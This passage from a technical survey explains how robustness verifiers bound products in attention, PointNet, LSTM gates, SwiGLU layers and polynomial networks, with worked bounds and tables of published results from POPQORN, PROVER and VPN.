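However, the slopes as printed do not give a sound bound. Suppose there are two words, with the first word's score in [0, 2] and the second's in [−2, 0]. The first word's weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Raising the first score to 2 increases the weight by 0.381, and so does lowering the second to −2. The plane adds the two increases, so it reaches 1.26 when both scores change. The true weight there is 0.982, so the supposed lower bound is too high, and it even exceeds 1, the maximum for any attention weight.

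The published proof measures every increase from the corner, although the second change starts from a weight that the first has already raised. The error is small on narrow ranges, and the plane is only 0.001 too high when both ranges have width 0.2. But any excess invalidates a proof, so GaLileo's radii are not certified unless the program that computed them used different slopes. The figures for DeepT and the forward-backward planes do not depend on this formula.

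### The same task in point clouds

PointNet, a network that classifies objects from sets of points in space, has no attention layers but contains the same kind of dot product. It computes an alignment matrix from all the points and multiplies the points, or features derived from them, by that matrix, so moving the points changes both factors. With a 3 × 3 matrix, each new coordinate is a sum of three products.

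3DVerifier, by Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), bounds these sums with the two fixed planes from the transformer paper and the same mixture of forward and backward passes. There is no softmax between the multiplication and the following layers. On 13-layer networks with 64 points, the average certified radius in the maximum norm was 0.248 with average pooling and 0.122 with maximum pooling. An attack found harmful changes at average distances of 0.792 and 0.218, respectively, so the certified radii were 31% and 56% of those distances. Each step of the radius search took about 24 seconds.

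## Bounding gated layers: LSTM gates and SwiGLU

A gated layer multiplies one computed signal by another, coordinate by coordinate. Each output is a single product, whereas attention scores and PointNet's alignment sum many products. The product is difficult to bound because at least one factor has usually just passed through a curved activation function. A verifier can bound the activation first and then apply the four McCormick planes, or it can bound the activation and the multiplication together.

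### The products in an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one frame at a time and carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state c and the hidden state h. At step t, it computes four weighted sums of the current frame and the previous hidden state. Three of them pass through the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o. The fourth passes through tanh and gives the new content n. The update is

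c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · n

h_t = o · tanh(c_t).

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate sets how much new content to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result to pass on.

All three multiplications are product terms. The initial cell state is a constant, so the first step has only two per unit. An LSTM with 32 units that reads seven frames therefore has 7 × 32 × 3 − 32 = 640 product terms if every frame can change.

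The gates limit the error of each product. A sigmoid's range is narrower than 1 and a tanh's is narrower than 2, so the worst two-plane error is below 0.5 for i · n and for o · tanh(c_t). For f · c_(t−1), it is below a quarter of the cell state's width, and this limit rises with sequence length because the cell state can grow by up to 1 per step.

### Two ways to bound a gate

Take the function σ(x)tanh(y), with x and y both in [0, 2]. The first procedure, composition, works as follows:

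1. Compute the ranges of the two activations, [0.5, 0.881] for σ(x) and [0, 0.965] for tanh(y).
2. Bound each activation by lines. Both curves bend downwards here, so the line through the end points is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound.
3. Write the four planes for the product of the two activations.
4. Replace the activations in each plane with their lines, following the sign rule.

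The second procedure searches for a plane Ax + By + C that bounds σ(x)tanh(y) directly, without introducing separate variables for the activations. The table compares the smallest-volume bounds each procedure allows, up to rounding. The true value of σ(x)tanh(y) at the centre is 0.557.

| Bound | Composition | Height at centre | Direct plane | Height at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.241y | 0.241 | 0.241y | 0.241 |
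| Upper | 0.19x + 0.21y + 0.205 | 0.605 | 0.15x + 0.308y + 0.101 | 0.559 |

The direct upper plane almost touches the function at the centre, and its mean error over the box is about 0.08, compared with 0.13 for composition. Composition loses accuracy both when it replaces the activations with tangents and when it replaces their product with a plane.

The lower bounds tie at the centre because no lower plane can be higher there. Any lower plane must be at or below the function at the corners (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the function equals 0 and 0.482. The centre is midway between these corners, so the plane's height there is at most their average, 0.241.

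Composing activation bounds with McCormick envelopes gives closed-form bounds and works for any activation that the verifier can already bound. It also keeps each multiplication as a separate step. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, uses this structure for LSTMs, so it can later split the range of either factor. A plane that bounds the whole gated product directly takes more work to find, and each new function needs its own proof that the plane is sound.

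### POPQORN: planes from gradient descent

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), the first verifier to give guaranteed radii for LSTMs, bounds each product directly with a pair of planes. It treats f · c_(t−1) as a function of the form σ(x)y and the other two products as σ(x)tanh(y). Horizontal planes at the function's minimum and maximum on the box are always sound bounds. To get tighter, tilted planes, POPQORN solves a constrained optimisation problem for each product by gradient descent. It then passes the bounds back from the output to the input in the usual way.

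The planes depend on the ranges of the gates, which depend on the perturbation radius. A binary search for the largest radius must therefore recompute the planes for each radius it tries.

Ko and colleagues tested LSTMs and plain recurrent networks on MNIST digits, with each digit fed in as 4, 7 or 14 frames. A plain recurrent network applies an activation to a weighted sum at each step, so it never multiplies two varying signals. The table compares the average certified radius with the average distance at which an attack changed the label, both in the maximum norm.

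| Frames | Units | Plain, certified | Plain, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.2957 | 0.0218 | 0.2893 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.3537 | 0.0218 | 0.3303 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

For LSTMs, the certified radius was 7% to 8% of the attack distance with four frames and 3% with 14. The plain networks had almost the same percentages. This suggests that the looseness in these small networks came more from the number of steps than from the products. The comparison is rough because an attack distance is only an upper limit on the true safe radius.

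The computation was slow. On a server with 16 GPUs, 1,000 images took about four hours with four frames and a day with 14, or about 4 and 23 minutes of GPU time per image, respectively.

Ko and colleagues also computed certified radii for individual words in questions that an LSTM classifies by the type of answer they call for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in one question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. They take this as a sign that the radii can show which words matter to the classifier.

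### PROVER: planes from sampling

PROVER, the verifier in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaces the gradient search for each plane with a small linear program. To find a lower plane, it takes three steps:

1. Pick 100 random points in the box.
2. Find the plane that lies on or below the function at all these points and has the smallest total gap to it. This is a linear program with only three unknowns, A, B and C.
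3. Compute the smallest gap between the function and the plane over the whole box, and shift the plane by that amount.

The third step makes the plane sound. After the second step, the plane may still cross the function between the sampled points, in which case the smallest gap between the function and the plane is negative. Adding this gap to C lowers the plane until it touches the function without crossing it.

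PROVER finds the smallest gap exactly, without a search. A smooth function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where its derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. For σ(x)tanh(y), PROVER finds the edge points by solving quadratic equations and the interior points by solving one quartic equation. It then evaluates the gap at all these points and takes the smallest value.

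For σ(x)y, the minimum cannot be in the interior. The paper uses second derivatives to prove that any interior point where both first derivatives are zero is a saddle, and so is higher than some of its neighbours.

With more samples, the result approaches the plane of smallest volume. As with McCormick planes, that plane may not suit the property being verified, so PROVER repeats the sampling on each of the four triangles that the diagonals cut from the box, while still checking soundness on the whole box. This gives the five candidates for the lower bound and five for the upper bound, and PROVER then tunes how each set is blended. Each product therefore requires ten linear programs.

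The paper illustrates the gain on a single LSTM step with one input in [−1.2, 1.2] and two outputs, where the task is to prove that the second output is larger. This requires a positive lower bound on the second output minus the first. One plane per side gives a bound of −0.11, and tuned blends give 0.01. The true minimum is about 0.10. However, the printed figures are not a valid proof, because one cell state reaches 0.77 but its printed range ends at 0.62. This error does not affect the general method.

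### What PROVER verified

The direct comparison between PROVER and POPQORN used ten MNIST images and an LSTM with 32 units and seven frames. Both verifiers searched for the largest safe change to one frame at a time. PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame, both with single planes and with tuned blends. For changes to the first frame, which pass through every later step, the average time per image was 65 seconds for PROVER with single planes, 348 seconds with tuned blends and 2,160 seconds for POPQORN.

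In a second test, all frames could change by up to 0.01, and PROVER tried to verify 100 correctly classified images for each network.

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Verified, single planes | Verified, tuned blends | Time, tuned (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
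| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

With more layers, single planes verified fewer images but tuned blends did not. The paper suggests that the extra layers give the optimiser more planes to adjust. Both versions verified fewer images as the number of frames increased. When the radius was raised to 0.013 on the two-layer network, single planes verified 39% of the images and tuned blends verified 89%.

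PROVER was also tested on speech, using an LSTM with two layers of 32 units that recognised spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy. The recordings averaged 14.7 frames. Perturbations ranged from −90 to −70 decibels relative to the signal, so the largest was about 1/3,000 of the recording's peak. With single planes, PROVER verified 86% of the recordings at −90 decibels and 70% at −80. At −70, it verified twice as many with tuned blends as with single planes.

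Before a recording reaches the network, a fixed routine squares some of its components and takes logarithms. PROVER bounds each square with a chord and a tangent instead of treating it as a general product. When PROVER used plain intervals for the squares and logarithms, the share of recordings it verified with single planes fell from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels and from 70% to 20% at −80.

A harder speech task had 35 possible words and used an LSTM with two layers of 50 units. Tuned blends verified 75% of the recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. The largest model had four layers of 256 units and classified human activities from motion sensors. For this model too, tuned blends verified more inputs than single planes at every radius.

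These experiments show that PROVER's planes are better than POPQORN's and faster to find. They do not compare direct planes with composition, so it remains unclear how much of PROVER's accuracy comes from bounding each gate and its partner together.

### Ranges over long sequences

In an LSTM, the ranges at one step depend on those at the step before. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* tests interval bounds on LSTMs and GRUs (recurrent networks with a simpler gated cell) that have two layers of width 64 and classify film reviews. For the median review, a small change to the state shrinks as the network reads more words, but the interval bound on that change grows by 17% to 132% per word.

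The paper measured the radius within which one word's vector could move with the label certified to stay the same, for words at different distances from the end of the text. At 16 words from the end, the median radius with interval bounds was about 1/8,000 or less of its value for a word next to the end. At 128 words or more, interval bounds certified nothing.

Linear bounds avoided this collapse only if the intermediate ranges also came from backward passes. In a test on 20 reviews per model, the radius this method certified at a distance of 64 words was at least a tenth of the adjacent-word radius on every review, but computing one bound took 160 to 181 seconds. CROWN-IBP, which uses interval ranges, certified nothing at that distance. Tighter planes therefore help little in an LSTM that reads long inputs unless the ranges are also tighter.

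### From LSTM gates to SwiGLU

Gates spread from recurrent networks to other designs. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, kept only the output gate of the LSTM and removed the tanh from the signal it multiplies. They called the result a gated linear unit, or GLU. With input x, it computes

σ(Wx + b) · (Vx + c),

where W and V are weight matrices, b and c are constants, and the multiplication is elementwise. We call Wx + b the gate input g and Vx + c the value v. Removing the tanh lets training signals pass through the value without shrinking, and the GLU learned faster than the version with tanh.

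Dauphin and colleagues also tested a bilinear layer, g · v, which omits the sigmoid and which they credit to Mnih and Hinton (2007). In a language model, replacing linear layers with bilinear ones cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 40 points. Adding the sigmoid cut it by another 20.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) used these layers in the feed-forward part of a transformer, between the attention layers, and tried other functions for the gate. All the variants have the form φ(g) · v. The table gives the prediction error (log-perplexity, lower is better) after full training, with equal numbers of parameters. An ordinary ReLU layer scored 1.677.

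| Layer | Gate φ(g) | Values the gate can take | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | σ(g) | between 0 and 1 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g | any number | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g) | 0 and above | 1.645 |
| GEGLU | g times the normal distribution function at g | about −0.170 and above | 1.633 |
| SwiGLU | g · σ(g), called SiLU or Swish | about −0.278 and above | 1.636 |

Shazeer did not explain the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, later traced it mainly to faster training. They describe SwiGLU as the variant that modern language models use most often in their feed-forward layers. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. T5-v1.1 and Gemma use GEGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU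 Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

Each hidden unit of such a layer adds one product term per word. Shazeer's models had 2,048 hidden units per layer, so each gated layer adds 65,536 product terms for a 32-word sentence if every word's vector can vary. Each attention layer in the same models, with 768 coordinates per word, needs about 1.57 million multiplications for that sentence. A gated layer adds only about 4% as many products as an attention layer, but an ordinary ReLU layer would add none.

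The GLU variants differ in what the verifier has to relax. A bilinear layer needs only the four McCormick planes, since both factors are linear in the layer's input. A ReGLU unit is the constant 0 if its gate input is never positive, and it reduces to a bilinear unit if its gate input is never negative. GLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU always have a curved gate, so the verifier has to relax the gate as well as the product.

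### One SwiGLU unit, step by step

Suppose a backward pass gives the bounds g ∈ [−1, 2] and v ∈ [−1, 1]. Composition then bounds SiLU(g) · v in four steps, with all figures rounded so that the bounds stay sound.

**Range of the gate.** SiLU has its minimum of about −0.278 at g ≈ −1.28 and increases to the right of that point. The whole range of g lies there, so evaluating SiLU at the two ends of the range gives the bounds on the gate's output, s = SiLU(g) ∈ [−0.269, 1.762].

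**Lines for the gate.** SiLU is convex between about −2.4 and 2.4. The line through the end points is therefore an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. With the tangent at 0, this gives

0.5g ≤ s ≤ 0.677g + 0.409.

**Planes for the product.** The two lower planes for s · v are

- −s − 0.269v − 0.269 (low-corner)
- s + 1.762v − 1.762 (high-corner).

The low-corner plane contains −s, so the verifier follows the sign rule and substitutes the upper line for s. The high-corner plane contains +s, so the verifier substitutes the lower line. In an equal blend of the two planes, s cancels, and the verifier doesn't need a line for the gate.

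| Lower plane | In terms of g and v | Minimum on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Low-corner | −0.677g − 0.269v − 0.678 | −2.301 |
| High-corner | 0.5g + 1.762v − 1.762 | −4.024 |
| Equal blend | 0.7465v − 1.0155 | −1.762 |

The true minimum of the product is −1.762, so the equal blend is exact for this unit by itself. Since the range of v is symmetric about 0, the upper planes are mirror images of the lower ones.

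The gate's output has width 2.03 and the value has width 2. The product of these widths is W = 4.06, so the largest error with two planes is W/4, or about 1.02.

The bounds are tighter when the verifier treats SiLU as a single function. If it computes g · σ(g) as an ordinary product with the interval rule, the gate's range becomes [−0.881, 1.762], because the rule combines g = −1 with the largest value of the sigmoid. The worst error then rises to 1.32, not counting the error from relaxing the extra product.

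### Bounded and unbounded gates

Doubling the radius of both inputs about their centres gives g in [−2.5, 3.5] and v in [−2, 2]. The gate's range is now [−0.279, 3.398], and the worst error rises from 1.02 to 3.68. This increase is slightly less than fourfold because SiLU never falls below −0.279.

In this larger box, the range of g includes the point where SiLU reaches its minimum, which is lower than its value at the left end, SiLU(−2.5) = −0.190. A program that evaluates SiLU only at the two ends, which is safe for ReLU or the sigmoid, would get a range that is too narrow, and the resulting planes would not be sound.

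The table compares SwiGLU with the original GLU on the same inputs, and on a third box with the radii doubled again.

| Range of g | Range of v | SiLU gate, width | SwiGLU, worst error | Sigmoid gate, width | GLU, worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] | 2.03 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| [−2.5, 3.5] | [−2, 2] | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| [−5.5, 6.5] | [−4, 4] | 6.77 | 13.54 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

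The range of a sigmoid gate is always narrower than 1, so the worst two-plane error of a GLU unit is less than a quarter of the width of the value's range. For small ranges, the error grows with the square of the radius. Once the gate's range covers nearly all of the interval from 0 to 1, only the value's range can grow much further, so doubling the radius roughly doubles the error.

A SiLU gate has no upper bound. For large positive g it almost equals g, so the unit behaves almost bilinearly and the error keeps growing roughly with the square of the radius. The gates in GEGLU and ReGLU also have no upper bound. Of the five gated layers in Shazeer's table, only the GLU has a bounded gate, and it had the highest prediction error.

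The same property rules out a simpler kind of proof, which multiplies the size of the input change by a fixed limit on how fast the layer's output can change. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that SwiGLU's rate of change is unbounded over all inputs but bounded on any closed, bounded region. A verifier therefore has to establish input ranges before it can prove anything about a SwiGLU layer.

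### Direct planes for a gate times a value

For fixed g, the product φ(g) · v is linear in v, and so is the gap between the product and a plane. For each g, the gap is therefore smallest at one end of v's range, so a direct plane is sound on the whole box if it is sound on the two edges v = l and v = u. This holds for any activation φ, including SiLU, and it gives PROVER's result for σ(x)y without second derivatives. PROVER's own argument requires the activation's slope to be nonzero everywhere, so it would not carry over unchanged to SiLU, whose slope is zero at its minimum.

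On each edge, the plane becomes a line in g, and the two lines have the same slope A. This gives a simple recipe for a lower plane Ag + Bv + C:

1. Choose the slope A.
2. On the edge v = l, raise the line until it touches l · φ(g). Its constant is p, the minimum of l · φ(g) − Ag over the range of g.
3. On the edge v = u, do the same with u · φ(g), which gives the constant q.
4. Set B = (q − p)/(u − l) and C = p − Bl, so that the plane passes through both lines.

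No other sound plane with slope A is higher anywhere on the box, because neither line can be raised without losing soundness and the plane is linear between them. Every plane from composition is a sound plane with some slope A, so the recipe can always match or improve on it by using the same slope. The verifier can tune A, the only remaining choice, by gradient ascent, as it would a mixing weight. Each of the two minimisations involves only one variable, but the verifier has to find the true minimum, or a number below it, to stay sound.

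In the example with v in [−1, 1], the recipe cannot improve on composition at the centre of the box. The products at the corners (−1, 1) and (2, −1) are −0.269 and −1.762. The centre is midway between these corners, so the value of any lower plane there is at most the average of the two products, about −1.02, which the equal blend already reaches.

The result is different if the value cannot change sign. Keep g in [−1, 2] but let v lie in [1, 3]. At the centre, where g = 0.5 and v = 2, the product is 0.622. Composition can place a lower plane no higher than 0.043 there, whichever tangent and mixing weight it uses. The recipe with A = 1.01 gives the plane

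1.01g + 0.106v − 0.4,

which has height 0.317 at the centre. The error there falls from 0.58 to 0.31.

Composition loses more here because each of its lower planes now includes s with a positive coefficient, and the verifier has to use the same tangent to SiLU for every value of v. The direct plane touches the product at g ≈ 1.33 on the edge v = 1 and at g ≈ −0.33 on the edge v = 3. Direct planes are therefore worth trying first on units whose value keeps the same sign throughout the region.

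### Published results for SwiGLU networks

A search of arXiv found no published verification of a network with SwiGLU, GEGLU or plain GLU feed-forward layers, so this section reports no certified radii or running times for them. Such work may exist outside arXiv.

The closest results are for recurrent layers in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, which used two-layer models of width 64. In the models based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent cell, each step adds a term of the form σ(s) · Wx to the state, where s is also computed from x. A GLU contains the same kind of product. In the Mamba-type model, each step multiplies a signal that has passed through SiLU by two other signals computed from it.

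The paper bounded these products mainly with intervals. For small perturbations of ordinarily trained models with these and similar layers, the intervals overstated the possible loss of margin by a factor of 508 to 178,000. None of the ordinarily trained models had any certified reviews when an attacker could replace words with synonyms. Training for tight intervals reduced the factor to about 2. In a later round of such training, the minGRU-type model classified 83.7% of reviews correctly and had certificates for 72.2%. Those certificates also held when a perturbed passage was repeated any number of times before the review.

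These figures do not predict how well a SwiGLU transformer could be verified, because the models are small, have no attention layers and owe most of their certificates to special training. Results on ReLU networks do not predict this either, because the errors of ReLUs and products grow at different rates as the ranges widen.

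## Bounding polynomial layers

The bilinear variant of a gated layer multiplies two linear functions of its input once. A polynomial network repeats this multiplication and has no activation functions, so products are its only source of relaxation error.

### How the degree rises

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, presented the first verifier for these networks. In the design they mainly study, each hidden unit computes

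h₁ = a₁, and then hₙ = (1 + aₙ) · hₙ₋₁ for n = 2, …, N.

Each aₙ is a weighted sum of the network's inputs with its own trained weights. The class scores are weighted sums of the final values h_N, plus constants. Multiplying out the first steps gives

h₂ = a₁ + a₁a₂

h₃ = a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₁a₂a₃.

Each step multiplies by another linear function of the input, which raises the degree by one. This design needs far fewer parameters than a general polynomial. With 784 inputs, a general polynomial of degree 3 has about 81 million coefficients per class score, while a network of degree 3 with 25 hidden units has 58,800 weights before its output layer.

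Other versions mix the hidden units between steps, replace the weighted sums with convolutions, or feed one polynomial network into another. Stacking two networks of degree 2 gives a polynomial of degree 4.

### One set of planes per step

A unit of degree N contains N − 1 product terms, and each gets its own four McCormick planes. The factor 1 + aₙ is exactly linear in the input, so only hₙ₋₁ carries errors from earlier steps.

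Suppose that every aₙ lies in [−r, r] and that they vary independently. The worst two-plane error of a product, W/4, is the product of the two half-widths. For h₂, both half-widths are r, so the error is r². The range of h₂ is [−r(1 + r), r(1 + r)], so the next product adds an error of up to r · r(1 + r). In general, the step that reaches degree N adds up to

r²(1 + r)^(N−2).

The total error also includes what earlier steps pass on. At the centre of the box, where every aₙ is 0, each new step multiplies the earlier error by 1 − r and then adds its own. If the verifier keeps both planes of each pair and r is at most 1, the total there is

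(r/2) · [(1 + r)^(N−1) − (1 − r)^(N−1)].

| Degree | New error, r = 0.1 | Total at centre, r = 0.1 | New error, r = 1 | Total at centre, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0121 | 0.0301 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0133 | 0.0404 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.0177 | 0.0735 | 64 | 64 |

Each step adds only slightly more error than the one before when r = 0.1, but the error doubles with each degree when r = 1.

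No convex bound could avoid this doubling. At the corner where a₁ = −r and every other aₙ = r, the unit's value is −r(1 + r)^(N−1). At the opposite corner it is r(1 − r)^(N−1). The centre is midway between these corners, so a convex lower bound at the centre is at most the average of the two values, which equals minus the total error above.

For an input of 784 pixels with weights of size 1/28, a perturbation radius of 0.01 gives r = 0.28. In a trained network, the ranges of the aₙ are rarely centred on 0. The range of the hidden value then grows at each step by at most the largest absolute value of 1 + aₙ, so a unit with large positive aₙ loses accuracy faster than in the table.

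### When repeated planes match the envelope

The four planes give the envelopes of a product of two factors. Applying them repeatedly to a longer product can give looser bounds than the envelopes of the whole product. Luedtke and colleagues prove that the repeated bounds equal the envelopes if every factor's range is symmetric about 0. They credit Ryoo and Sahinidis with the same result for factors in [0, 1]. That result extends to any ranges that start at 0.

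Both results follow from a matching argument. For three factors x, y and w in [−1, 1], the product p = xy is −1 or 1, the ends of its range, at every corner.

1. Any point that the planes for xy allow is a weighted average of the corners in x and y.
2. Any point that the planes for pw allow is a weighted average of the corners in p and w.
3. Both averages give the same p. Since p can only be −1 or 1 at the corners, they must put the same total weight on each value.
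4. We can therefore combine them into one weighted average of the corners in x, y and w. The envelopes allow every such average, so the planes are no looser.

The argument fails if the inner product takes a third value at some corner. This happens in a polynomial network with r = 1, where a₁(1 + a₂) has the corner values −2, 0, 0 and 2. At a₁ = 0, a₂ = −1 and a₃ = 0, the factor 1 + a₂ is 0, so both envelopes of h₃ equal 0. The first set of planes correctly gives h₂ = 0, but the second set uses only the range of h₂, which is [−2, 2], and allows any h₃ from −2 to 2.

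Moving a₁ to the end of the multiplication fixes this case, because (1 + a₂)(1 + a₃) is 0 or 4 at every corner and the matching argument then applies. For r between 0 and 1, the product computed first takes three values at the corners, so the argument no longer guarantees an exact result.

Luedtke and colleagues give two further examples in which the envelopes meet but the repeated planes leave a gap. In the first, three factors lie in [1, u], and the gap can be (u − 1)². The paper gives this gap as u² − u, but the two bounds it lists differ by (u − 1)². For example, when u = 3 and the factors are 2, 3 and 1, the product is 6, but multiplying the last two factors first gives planes that allow anything from 4 to 8. The second example has n factors, one in [0, 2] and the rest in [−2, 2], and a gap of 2^(n+1).

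Speakman and Lee (2015), in *Quantifying Double McCormick*, calculated the volume that the planes enclose for each of the three orders of multiplying three nonnegative factors. They reported many situations in which the worst order is much looser than the best, while the best is only slightly looser than the envelopes. Speakman, Yu and Lee (2016), in *Experimental validation of volume-based comparison for double-McCormick relaxations*, found that these volumes accurately predicted the quality of the bounds on difficult optimisation problems built from three-factor products.

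Those formulas do not cover a₁, whose range includes negative numbers. Makhoul and Speakman (2025), in *Volume Formulae for the Convex Hull of the Graph of a Trilinear Monomial*, extended the formula for the volume of the envelopes to such ranges, but not yet the formulas for repeated planes, so a verifier would still have to compute the bounds to compare the orders.

### Making the whole margin convex

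Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not bound the products one by one. Their verifier, VPN, takes the margin g between the correct class and one rival as a single function of the input z and adds a quadratic:

g(z) + α · [(z₁ − l₁)(z₁ − u₁) + … + (z_d − l_d)(z_d − u_d)].

Inside the box, each bracketed product is zero or negative, so the new function never exceeds g. If α is large enough, the new function is also convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, which is a lower bound on the margin.

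The required α depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature of g in any direction, and the added quadratic raises every curvature by 2α. So α must be at least half the size of the most negative eigenvalue anywhere in the box. VPN finds a suitable value in three steps:

1. Use interval bound propagation to find a range for every entry of the Hessian.
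2. Build one matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is no higher than that of any Hessian within those ranges. Its entries are the midpoints of the ranges, and each diagonal entry is reduced by half the total width of the ranges in its row.
3. Estimate the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by it, and set α to half of that.

For a colour photograph of 96 × 96 pixels, the Hessian has about 764 million entries. VPN never stores this matrix, because the network's structure lets VPN multiply it by a vector directly. The computation grows only in proportion to the degree, the number of inputs and the number of hidden units.

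If the bound is not positive, VPN halves the widest input range, bounds each part with the same α, and runs a gradient search for counterexamples in each. The error of the bound is at most α/4 times the sum of the squared widths of the input ranges, so it approaches zero as the parts shrink. The method is therefore complete in theory, meaning that it eventually settles every case except exact ties. But halving one of 784 equal ranges reduces the worst-case error by only about 0.1%.

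Stopping the numerical steps early can make the result slightly unsound, because gradient descent approaches the minimum from above and the repeated multiplication approaches the eigenvalue from below. The first error is easy to fix, since any tangent plane to a convex function is a lower bound whose minimum over the box can be computed exactly. The largest row sum of absolute entries is a safe but looser substitute for the eigenvalue.

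### Comparing the quadratic with the planes

For one product xy, the added quadratic has no advantage over keeping both McCormick planes. VPN can also use a separate α for each input. With the recommended scaling, this gives the curved bound that Huang and colleagues used to derive their tangent planes for attention.

The advantage comes from treating all the products together. Take the earlier example

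(z₁ + z₂)(z₃ + z₄) − (z₁ − z₂)(z₃ − z₄),

with each input in [−1, 1]. Separate planes give a lower bound of −8 at the centre. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so α = 1, and the convex function simplifies to

(z₁ + z₄)² + (z₂ + z₃)² − 4.

Its minimum is −4, the true minimum of the expression.

The difference can be much larger in a network. Suppose a margin adds up 16 hidden units of degree 2, with 784 inputs and a perturbation radius of 0.01. Suppose also that all 32 weight vectors are orthogonal with entries of size 1/28, which random weights roughly resemble. If every aₙ is 0 at the unperturbed input, the planes are off by 0.078 per product there, or 1.25 in total, and no choice of mixing weights can reduce this. The total is large because summing the planes adds up 16 worst cases that no single input can produce together. The Hessian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so α = ½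 and the added quadratic is off by at most 0.039, which is 32 times less.

This comparison is cleanest at degree 2, where the Hessian is constant and VPN computes it exactly. From degree 3 up, the Hessian varies with the input, so VPN has to bound it with intervals.

### Results at low degree

Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find the exact minimum of a quadratic function. They used degree-2 networks with 16 hidden units, the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and a limit of 60 seconds per rival class. "Undecided" is the number of images on which VPN ran out of time.

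| Dataset | Radius | Verified, VPN | Undecided, VPN | Time, VPN (s) | Verified, Gurobi | Time, Gurobi (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.013 | 890 | 0 | 1.8 | 890 | 15.1 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 155 | 16 | 1.5 | 162 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 277 | 0 | 1.0 | 277 | 250.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 28 | 5 | 0.9 | 31 | 87.9 |
| STL10 | 1/255 | 113 | 3 | 3.6 | – | out of memory |

VPN was 250 times faster than Gurobi on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius and gave the same results. At the larger radii it left a few images undecided, while Gurobi settled all of them. Gurobi must store the full quadratic function, which was too large to store for the 96 × 96 images in STL10, and it cannot handle polynomials of higher degree in this form.

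The second comparison, on convolutional networks of degree 2 and 4, included plain intervals and DeepT-Fast, a version of the zonotope verifier DeepT. For a single product, DeepT-Fast's treatment is like averaging the two planes in each pair. Verified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe. The last column gives the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, which no sound verifier can exceed.

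| Dataset, degree | Radius | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 0.015 | 0% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0.026 | 0% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1/255 | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 0% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |

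VPN came within about two percentage points of the limit at both radii for degree 2, but fell 14 points short at the larger radius for degree 4.

VPN took much longer than DeepT-Fast. On the degree-2 CIFAR-10 network, VPN averaged 136 seconds at a radius of 1/255 and 89 seconds at 2/255, while DeepT-Fast averaged 2.0 and 0.6 seconds. On a degree-4 STL10 network, VPN averaged 2,481 seconds and verified 21.7% of the images, while DeepT-Fast averaged 26 seconds and verified 14.7%.

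Larger images were also harder to verify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three networks of degree 4 on STL10 at different resolutions and tested them at a radius of 1/255. VPN verified 17.9% of the images at 32 × 32 pixels, against a limit of 18.0%, but only 4.8% at 96 × 96 pixels, against a limit of 10.6%. The network was easier to attack at the higher resolution, which lowered the limit, but the wider gap between the verified percentage and the limit means that the bounds were also looser.

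### Failure at high degree

Another test used fully connected MNIST networks of degrees 5 and 8, trained separately and matched in size to standard ReLU benchmarks. The perturbation radius differs between some rows.

| Degree | Hidden units | Verified by VPN | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
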